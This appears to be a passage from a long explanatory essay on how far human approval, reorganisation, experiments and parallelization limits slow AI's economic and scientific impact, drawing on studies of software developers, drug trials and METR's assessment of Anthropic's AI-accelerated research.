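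Cowen expects the other obstacles to matter more as AI gets stronger, as Amdahl's law would suggest. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he lists energy, data, regulation, human stupidity and sluggish institutions as possible obstacles. Energy and data are not human decisions, so even on his account people cause only some of the bottlenecks.

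Cowen also argued in a 2026 talk that "human bottlenecks" would keep AI from raising economic growth much beyond 2.5% a year, from about 2%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After thirty years, the extra half-point would leave the country about 16% richer than it would otherwise be, which is a large gain by the standards of economic policy but tiny compared with the change Vinge described.

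The figure is an informed judgment, and it is an average, so individual industries could differ widely from it. Growth would rise by half a point if every industry grew half a point faster, or if a fifth of the economy grew two and a half points faster and the rest grew no faster. In the second case, change could easily come faster than workers in that fifth could retrain.

The trading firm Citadel Securities, cited in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), argues that AI's ability to help build better AI does not mean its use in the economy will feed on itself in the same way, and that commentators who assume so are confused. A model that writes code may speed up work on the next model, but a law firm that has reorganised around AI does not make the firm across the street reorganise any faster.

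An economy can change faster than its existing companies do if new companies take their clients and replace them. This works best where customers are free to leave, as they are with law firms and software companies, and hardly works for a tax office or a school district. So Cowen's argument is more convincing for the public and subsidised industries he has in mind than for others.

### Electric motors in old factories

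The standard historical test of this argument is the electrification of factories. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to pass half, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came only after the First World War.

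The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was writing for economists who could not understand why productivity was growing so slowly despite a wave of inventions in electronics and communications. The history of the dynamo, or electric generator, suggested to him that they might have to wait for the gains.

A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine, which turned shafts that ran the length of the building. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Builders stacked the floors close to the engine, and managers put machines where the shafts could reach them, even when this meant carrying half-finished goods up and down stairs. Many owners electrified by swapping the steam engine for a large electric motor and leaving the shafts and belts in place, which saved some fuel but not much else.

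The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread over a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work. One person could run one machine without turning every shaft in the building. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places this shift between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive reduced the energy factories needed, but he considered the greater output from the same capital and labour more important.

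Steam had also been slow. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830 (IMF, 2025), some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam made up too small a share of the economy to affect its growth. To get the full benefit, owners also had to move their workers into factories.

This history is good evidence that reorganisation takes time, but human slowness explains only part of the forty years. Electricity was expensive at first, and a sound factory building lasts for decades, so an owner who kept a working steam plant until it wore out may have been making the right choice. AI requires less of this kind of investment from the firms that use it, because it reaches them through computers and networks they already own, and they don't have to rebuild their premises. Vinge meant something close to this in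 1998 when he predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure.

The delays also appear to be getting shorter. Steam took about sixty years to raise productivity noticeably, and electricity took about forty. American productivity revived in the mid-1990s, about twenty-five years after the first microprocessors appeared in 1971. Each figure depends on the starting date chosen, and three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to treat a forty-year delay as fixed by human nature. A fifteen-year delay would still be far too long to fit Vinge's prediction, though short enough to worry anyone planning a career.

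The comparison with factories also assumes that AI is the kind of invention that becomes more useful when people reorganise work around it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the dynamo with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. After that, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. An office that uses AI to write the same emails in half the time gets a one-time gain, as with the light bulb. To get the effect of a dynamo, it would need to change what work it does and who does it.

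### Why people took up AI so quickly

Consumer uptake of AI seems to contradict all these accounts of delay. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses this and other evidence to argue that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and that adoption has been speeding up from one technology to the next. By May 2026, 62% of Americans surveyed reported using generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

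Narayanan and Kapoor think ChatGPT's famous first two months, when it gained about 100 million users, show very little. Instagram was useful only once a person's friends had joined, and Netflix charged a subscription, while anyone could try ChatGPT alone and for free. Those first users were also the curious ones. Over the following year, ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users, so its growth fell from about 50 million a month to about 8 million. But the slowdown did not last long enough to help their case, since the share of Americans using AI has kept climbing.

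Their better argument is that the number of users doesn't show much about what people do with a technology. In 2025 Narayanan cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That averages 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that an hour with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it.

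Doctors show the same pattern. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most were using AI, but this included using software that types up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Companies have moved more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms were using AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the adopters employ 32% of workers. But 57% of the adopters used it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often in sales and marketing, and two-thirds used it to help people with their existing tasks. Most of these firms have added AI without reorganizing their work around it, much as the old factories installed electric motors but kept their drive shafts.

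Reorganising around AI takes longer than using it because more people have to act. A clerk at an insurance company can start drafting letters with a chatbot this afternoon, see at once whether it helps, and stop tomorrow. The letters get written sooner, but a customer with a flooded kitchen waits just as long for the money, because the claim still has to wait for an assessor and then for a manager's signature. To pay such claims within an hour, the company would have to decide which payments need no signature, connect computer systems that were never meant to share data, find other work for some of the assessors, and satisfy its regulator. These changes depend on one another, so the slowest holds up the rest, and anyone who expects to lose by them has a reason to delay them.

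Deployment may be less delayed than it appears. At 23% of firms, employees were using AI for their own tasks, and some of these firms had not adopted it as organisations. When staff start without waiting for a decision, managers have less control of deployment than the argument assumes. Revenue is another sign that use is becoming more serious. One reader of AI as Normal Technology said the paper was probably underestimating diffusion, because revenue from AI had grown faster than almost any before it. The same reader noted that revenue is a flawed measure, because newer models generate more text for the same question and so cost more to use.

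Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the sense of sudden, overwhelming change to people's tendency to overrate whatever change they are living through. They now think it has a real cause. Families who got the internet in the 1990s had usually tried it at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become affordable, and they learned to use it as it slowly improved. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, and each of them has to decide at once whether to bother with it. Instant release does not speed up learning much, but it greatly increases the number of decisions people face.

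This kind of delay can end quickly, as it did with OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nearly a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people change their habits slowly. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that picked the model automatically. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically, even though people had not changed their habits any faster, because they no longer had to make the choice.

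## What happened when writing software became much faster?

Software is the best test so far of whether slow human steps hold back a fast machine. AI has made writing code much faster, but people still do much of the work that follows. Programmers also leave dated public records of each step, so economists can measure how much of the speedup remains at each later step.

Many of those records are on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Suppose a developer wants a weather app to show wind speed. She writes some lines of code, usually in several files, and saves the related changes together as a commit. When the feature is ready, she opens a pull request to ask others on the project to review the change and merge it into the main version. Users get the feature only when the project bundles it with many other changes into a release, the numbered version they install.

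### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents complete a whole task and submit a pull request.

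Demirer and colleagues matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers from the same time would be misleading, because many of the others may be using AI without leaving a trace. The researchers measured each person's weekly output against that person's own average before the adoption date, and took their main figures from weeks 21 to 30 afterwards, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

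People may also try a new tool just as they enter a busy period. To see how much this mattered, the economists applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a software packaging tool that may itself save some time, raised commits by 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the AI result.

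| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | About 30% |

The last column adds up the effects of three generations of tools, including autonomous agents. Autonomous agents alone added 34% to commits. Demirer and colleagues give no figure for the agents' effect on releases because agents cannot publish a release themselves.

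The percentages also weight every developer equally. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 40. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the total code written rose by less than the averages suggest.

The figure for releases excludes anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which leaves only 2,800 of the about 17,300 people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If these are the more active developers, who gain less from AI, then part of the fall from 180% to 30% reflects a change in who is counted. That is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since Demirer and colleagues find a similar decline among developers at different levels of activity. The estimate for releases is also fragile because it differs between agents, at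 29% for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of the two other interactive agents.

### Testing the weak-link explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with the weak-link theory: each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. They fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort. If the output of one stage rises by a factor *A* and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the output of that next stage rises by

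*G* = 1 / (0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Applying the formula to 1.54 gives 1.30 times as many commits, and three more rounds, for pull requests, projects and releases, reduce the figure to 1.09, a 9% rise in releases. The measured rise was 10%, so the fit is good, although a model with two adjustable numbers should come fairly close to five data points.

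Even with an infinite amount of code, the same chain would raise releases by only about 9%. In this model, tripling the code already brings nearly all of that gain.

Yet interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. The model allows this only if the agents also help with later stages, for example by explaining a change to the person who has to review it. So the results that support the weak-link theory also suggest that agents are strengthening some of the links. Developers can strengthen them too, by using the time they save on writing code to do more review. The model, which its authors describe as highly stylised, leaves out this shift in developers' time.

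### Padding, low demand and delay

The decline may have other causes. AI tends to write wordy code, so some of the extra lines may be padding, in which case there was less extra work to lose between writing and release. Demirer and colleagues accept this for lines and files but not for commits, since a wordy commit still counts as one. Developers also don't seem to be splitting their work into smaller commits, because the average commit did not get shorter. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that commits made with agents are larger than those people make alone. But both studies measure size in lines, so neither can detect commits that contain more text but less work. Padding may therefore also account for some of the increase in commits.

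Low demand could also hold back releases, since developers have little reason to polish an app that nobody wants. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and Google's app store recovered somewhat after a long decline. But in each of these stores, each month's new apps got no more total use in their first three months than those from earlier months had.

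Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people lack the time to find them. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, which they take as a sign that the additional apps do little for users. That interpretation may be too pessimistic, because the number of apps that found at least a small audience probably rose (14% of 100,000 is more than 21% of 50,000). App store data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be very valuable even with only twelve users.

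The third possibility is delay. A project that publishes one version a year may show no change 30 weeks after its developers adopt an agent, however much code they have written. The measured effect on releases grew gradually, as one would expect if some finished work had not yet reached users. Many important projects had also barely started using AI. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examined 5,682 collections of code on which much other software depends. The share of commits in which developers declared help from AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Developers need not declare it, so the true share is higher, but the steep rise suggests that any effect on releases in 2025 was an early one.

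CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests code for software teams, analysed 28 million build-and-test runs, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Activity was up 59%, but the median team got 7% fewer changes into its main version, and the share of builds that succeeded fell to a five-year low of 70.8%. Delay alone does not explain the fall in changes, because if finished work were merely taking time to arrive, the number reaching the main version should have risen slowly. However, a few very busy teams may account for much of the 59% rise, so it and the 7% fall may describe different teams.

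### The work after the code is written

Code review is part of the slow work. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reported that engineers at Google spent about an hour on average getting each of their changes through review. That hour covers only active work, such as answering comments and making corrections, and leaves out the reviewers' own time. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who spends three hours writing a change and one hour on review can become at most four times as fast, however quickly a machine writes the code.

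The figure dates from May 2023, before coding agents, and Google was already trying to reduce it. Its engineers had trained a model to draft the edits that reviewers' comments called for. The model could suggest an edit for about half of the comments, and authors accepted 40% to 50% of the suggestions they looked at. The hour could therefore be shortened, but authors spent part of it deciding whether a suggestion was right, and a faster model does not do that for them.

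Outside large companies, there may be only one person to review code. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 pull requests that AI agents made in mid-2025, and Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that one developer usually reviewed the agent's work alone.

Developers also throw away much of what agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. About 59% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit. Developers left out another 30%, and agents rewrote most of the rest. Users interrupted or corrected the agent after about half of their requests, while the agent stopped to ask what they meant only about 3% of the time. The developers were early adopters of a particular logging tool, so the figures may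 not hold for everyone, but they show how much human work can go into code that an agent has nominally written alone.

Leaving nearly everything to the agent did not save time in these sessions. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 100 lines took a median of 10.7 minutes, compared with 5.5 when people and agents shared the writing. The tasks may have differed, so this doesn't prove that sharing is faster. A larger proportion of the agent's code survived when it wrote nearly everything, but Baumann and colleagues note that users may have checked it less closely. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything still rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50%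 in recent months.

### METR's trials

AI slows a developer down when correcting its code takes longer than writing the code would have. This may have happened in a METR trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an error range of 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

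That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers in 4% less, though both error ranges include no effect (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial missed the work on which AI saved the most time. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI.

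These experiments measure how long a task takes, which may not be what matters most. A researcher might ask an agent for an interactive chart that would have taken days to program, but the agent doesn't really save those days if the researcher would never have made the chart by hand. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more *value* they produced with AI. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, according to O'Reilly. But the developers in the first trial had also believed that AI would help them, so self-reports like these are weak evidence about the size of the gain.

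The trials are consistent with the GitHub figures. A developer who finishes each task only a little faster can still produce far more commits by running several agents at once, or by taking on jobs that were not worth doing before. Somebody then has to decide what to do with the extra code.

### Maintainers who turn work away

That job often falls to maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project and decide which changes to accept. Strangers have always sent them pull requests, but the effort of writing one used to keep the numbers down. *The Final Bottleneck*, a February 2026 essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes what happened when writing one stopped taking effort. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. A maintainer who could review ten a day would need a working year to clear them, even if no more arrived.

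A queue of pull requests creates extra work, because other people keep changing the code while each request waits. Eventually the request no longer fits the code and somebody has to redo it, but by then its author may have lost interest. A maintainer can therefore work hard all week and still accept very little.

Ronacher's example of a remedy is Pi, a coding agent whose project automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. The maintainers also take what they call vacations from open-source contributions. This is a small case of throttling. The maintainers limit how much AI output reaches them without slowing down anyone's AI, much as Toyota's cards stopped one station from making more parts than the next could use. They lose some good contributions from strangers, but without the policy those might have gone unread anyway.

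Ronacher thought the usual alternative, handing the review to another machine, would solve only part of the problem. He expected AI to review code before any person saw it, but he argued that a machine cannot be accountable for what it ships, so someone who is accountable still has to understand the result. On this view, maintainers are slow because they are responsible for the code, and they will stay slow until someone finds another way to assign that responsibility. Ronacher did not claim to know how that might happen.

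### A rewrite that went much faster

A few months later, Jarred Sumner accepted more than a million lines of new code without reading most of them. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, can reject many such mistakes before the program runs, but Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that a small team would need a full year to move Bun to it. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with Claude agents.

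Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from one language to the other, then tried the method on three of Bun's 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file. Two others saw only the new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong and find out why, and a fourth corrected it. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, so the agents spent much of the remaining time fixing errors until Bun's tests passed.

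Two minutes into the full run, the agents had started undoing one another's work. Sumner stopped them and changed their instructions. His main job throughout was to read samples of what they were doing and, when something went wrong, correct the process that had produced the code instead of the code itself. At 500 lines an hour, a person would have needed a working year to read all the code.

Sumner could skip that reading because Bun already had a test suite that makes about a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so he could run them on both the old program and the new one. They could not catch everything, and the reviewing agents found errors in plausible-looking Rust code that had compiled, including one that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story, but the new program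 does run.

Sumner could also rely on the old program. An agent that was unsure what the new program should do could look at what the old one did, so nobody had to decide. In the terms of Liang's novelty bottleneck, hardly any of the decisions were novel. Bun's team was also changing its own software, so it could decide how much risk to accept. A maintainer with 2,500 pull requests from strangers has neither advantage. Each request proposes something new, and the maintainer has to decide whether the project should do it before checking whether it works.

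The speed also depended on slow work that people had done earlier. Bun's developers had spent years writing the program and collecting tests for it, often after something had broken. By contrast, a company that wants a new payroll system first has to find out what its payroll staff actually do, including the exceptions nobody wrote down, and then devise tests that would catch a wrong payment. Agents can help with both, but they have no existing program to consult for the answers.

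Even Bun's Rust version did not reach all its users as quickly as agents had written it. By 19 July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had found it running inside Claude Code on what he took to be millions of devices. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude Code, so it needed nobody else's consent. Other users could still get the new version only as a test release, about two months after the agents had finished. Willison also noted that Sumner had taken much longer to write about the rewrite than the rewrite itself had taken.

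## What would still take time if no one had to approve anything?

Sumner's agents could rewrite Bun in 11 days partly because software tests produce results within minutes. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug slows the scarring of a patient's lungs has to wait months, because lungs change slowly. That wait would remain even if no committee had to approve anything. We can find out how much of the pace of change depends on people's consent by supposing that everyone agrees to everything at once and seeing which delays remain.

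### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks what would run short once intelligence was plentiful, as an air force with plenty of pilots may run short of planes, and lists five limits.

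| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days or weeks to grow in a dish | A quicker experiment that answers the same question |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
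| Constraints from people | Drug trials have to meet legal requirements | Better rules, or science that needs fewer trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Removing the need for approval would reduce only the constraints that come from people, and some of those would remain. Amodei counts people's reluctance to change their habits among these constraints, and a patient who forgets to take pills would still forget.

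He expects the limits to hold firmly at first but loosen as capable systems find ways around them. In biology, he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial version since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it as a general editing tool. Much of that delay came from lacking the idea, more than from waiting for experiments.

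The example is a good one, though a missed idea is easier to spot afterwards than to pick out beforehand from the many that would have failed. CRISPR was also slow to become a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct it to cut a chosen piece of DNA, but regulators did not approve the first treatment until late 2023. A faster supply of ideas would not have shortened those eleven years unless some of the ideas were about how to test treatments.

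### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly had made the sceptical half of Amodei's case about sixteen years earlier in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. He was responding to a scenario popular with Singularity enthusiasts, in which a new AI system takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has a microscopic machine that can build better ones. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such a system appeared.

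Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. He argued that no one could work out how a cell ages by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary facts are not in the literature. Somebody has to do experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. A computer model of a cell might run much faster than the cell, but people would still have to check the model against real cells at the cells' own speed. In 1998, Max More made a similar point about waiting for experiments.

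In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could, in minutes or hours rather than the months an experiment might have taken. But it had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, but he gave less weight to the possibility that, once enough data existed, a machine could make many later experiments unnecessary.

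Kelly and Amodei disagree less than their tone suggests. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and Amodei accepts that cells will not grow any faster. They differ mainly on how many experiments a clever researcher needs. If an ordinary team needs 20 experiments to solve a problem, run one after another at three months each, the work takes five years. A better team that needs only five finishes in 15 months, even though each experiment takes just as long.

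### A drug that needs about ten years

Rentosertib shows how the waiting adds up. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

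| Period | What happened or should happen | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 to early 2021 | AI proposed a target and molecules, and chemists made and tested them | Laboratory work |
| Early 2021 to mid-2023 | Safety studies in animals, then first trials in people | Biology, manufacturing and permissions |
| Mid-2023 to November 2024 | A trial in 71 patients, who each took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks | Mostly finding patients |
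| November 2024 to September 2026 | Analysis and preparation for the Phase 3 trial | Mostly decisions and preparation |
| September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | The Phase 3 trial, then review by regulators | Finding patients, following them, and a final decision |

The whole process should take ten or eleven years. The dates are public, but dividing the time between causes takes some guesswork. Late trials in this disease usually follow each patient for about a year. That year, the 12 weeks of the earlier trial, the 18 months of laboratory work, and perhaps another year for animal studies and the first trials in people add up to about four years. Decisions, including most of the 22 months before Phase 3 and the regulators' final review, probably take about three more. The remaining three or four years are spent mainly on making the drug, setting up hospitals to take part, and finding patients.

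If every approval had been immediate, rentosertib would still have taken seven or eight years. Some of that time depended on people who weren't deciding whether to allow the drug. If all 71 patients had started treatment on the same day, their trial would have taken about three months instead of about 17. Recruitment took the rest of the time, largely because the disease is uncommon. Doctors had to find people who had it, met the trial's conditions and were willing to take an untested drug.

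AI sped up discovery the most, but discovery took only about a seventh of the total time, so even instant discovery would bring the drug to patients only 18 months sooner. AI could help more by choosing better drugs, since about nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. It could also find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted whether the lungs would worsen, which would cut a year of follow-up to weeks. But researchers would first have to compare that sign with patients' outcomes over a year or more.

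Regulators also use some of the decision time to look for harm, so cutting all three years would remove some safety checks. A drug that damages the liver after eight months of use looks safe in a 12-week trial.

### Research that has to happen in order

Insilico could in principle have treated all 71 patients at once, but it had to wait for their results before using them to plan the Phase 3 trial. A sudden supply of machine researchers would help less in fields where more of the research has to happen in order like this.

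The usual economic models of research leave out the limits on parallel work, so in them enough researchers can make a technology advance at any speed. Phil Trammell, who leads economic research at Epoch AI, thinks the mistake comes from treating ideas like goods (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). Two identical factories produce twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

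He asks readers to picture a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many engineers it hires, its productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later. The engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds of this. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids parallelization technology, and he includes the software with which Anthropic coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, the amount of useful research effort, *E*, is

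*E* = min(*R*, *P*)

where *R* is the effort available and *P* is the most that existing tools can put to use at one time. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can use only 10,000 of them productively, a second million adds nothing.

Two things keep *P* finite in AI research. First, experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for earlier ones. Each stage of training a model starts from the numbers the previous stage produced. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but getting the result of any one experiment much sooner requires faster chips or better methods. Second, a laboratory can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

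The researchers also have to coordinate by dividing up the promising directions, learning from one another's results and combining what they find. AI researchers should be much better at this than people in some respects, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

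His conclusion depends on how quickly *P* grows. Suppose an AI laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling in the quality of its algorithms lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose too that the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before because the easy ideas have gone. These numbers are invented, but they produce all three of Trammell's cases.

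| Growth in usable researchers per doubling | Months needed for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress explodes, with no limit to the doublings within 4 years |
| 1.6 times | 12, 11.3, 10.5, 9.9 | Progress explodes more slowly, over 16 years |
| 1.5 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress is steady and never speeds up |

The steady progress in the last row could still be faster than any progress before automation. In reality, physical limits would also keep the doublings from becoming infinitely quick. The important point is that the result is sensitive to the share of new researchers that the laboratory can use. That share changes modestly between the first row and the second, yet the explosion takes four times as long.

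Trammell thinks automation will probably still cause a technological explosion, and he does not claim that AI research is in the slow case. He thinks the tools for working in parallel have usually kept up with the number of researchers in the past, but he complains that almost nobody has measured how far these tools can keep up. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem show that a very large group can produce a proof, but without a run of 1,000 agents for comparison, nobody can tell how much the other 9,000 added.

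### Inside Anthropic

An AI laboratory should have fewer of these delays than almost any other workplace. Its experiments run on computers, and it needs no patients.

METR's staff had unusual access to Anthropic for their November 2026 assessment of the company. They studied internal data on models and computing power and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was a score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

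The estimate depends on METR's choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

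METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to, instead of about twice as fast.

People still run the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds them up as an assistant and cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, although they saw early signs that it soon might. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these quick answers very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain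 for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true, because by Amdahl's law, making a little over half of the work 12 times as fast doubles the overall speed.

Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what would follow if each piece of code still needed a fixed amount of other work. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on that other work, and coding then took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work and so produce twice as much code, not eight times as much. Either AI is speeding up the other work as well, or much of the extra code needs less thought, perhaps because engineers now test ideas that were not worth coding before. Kwa finds it plausible that AI more than doubles what researchers get done, but some of his colleagues disagree.

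METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters more here than the doubling, because it suggests that Anthropic is not about to reach Trammell's limits. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and it is not confident in its latest one.

The material Anthropic removed from the assessment included details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on a few people who have seen the evidence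 and found it hard to interpret.

The measure covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on these may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make its present pace look more impressive. But METR notes that the score has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in practice, and that some rates of growth have recently increased again.

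### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has greatly sped up, which the company meets if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same document that was less certain. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator.

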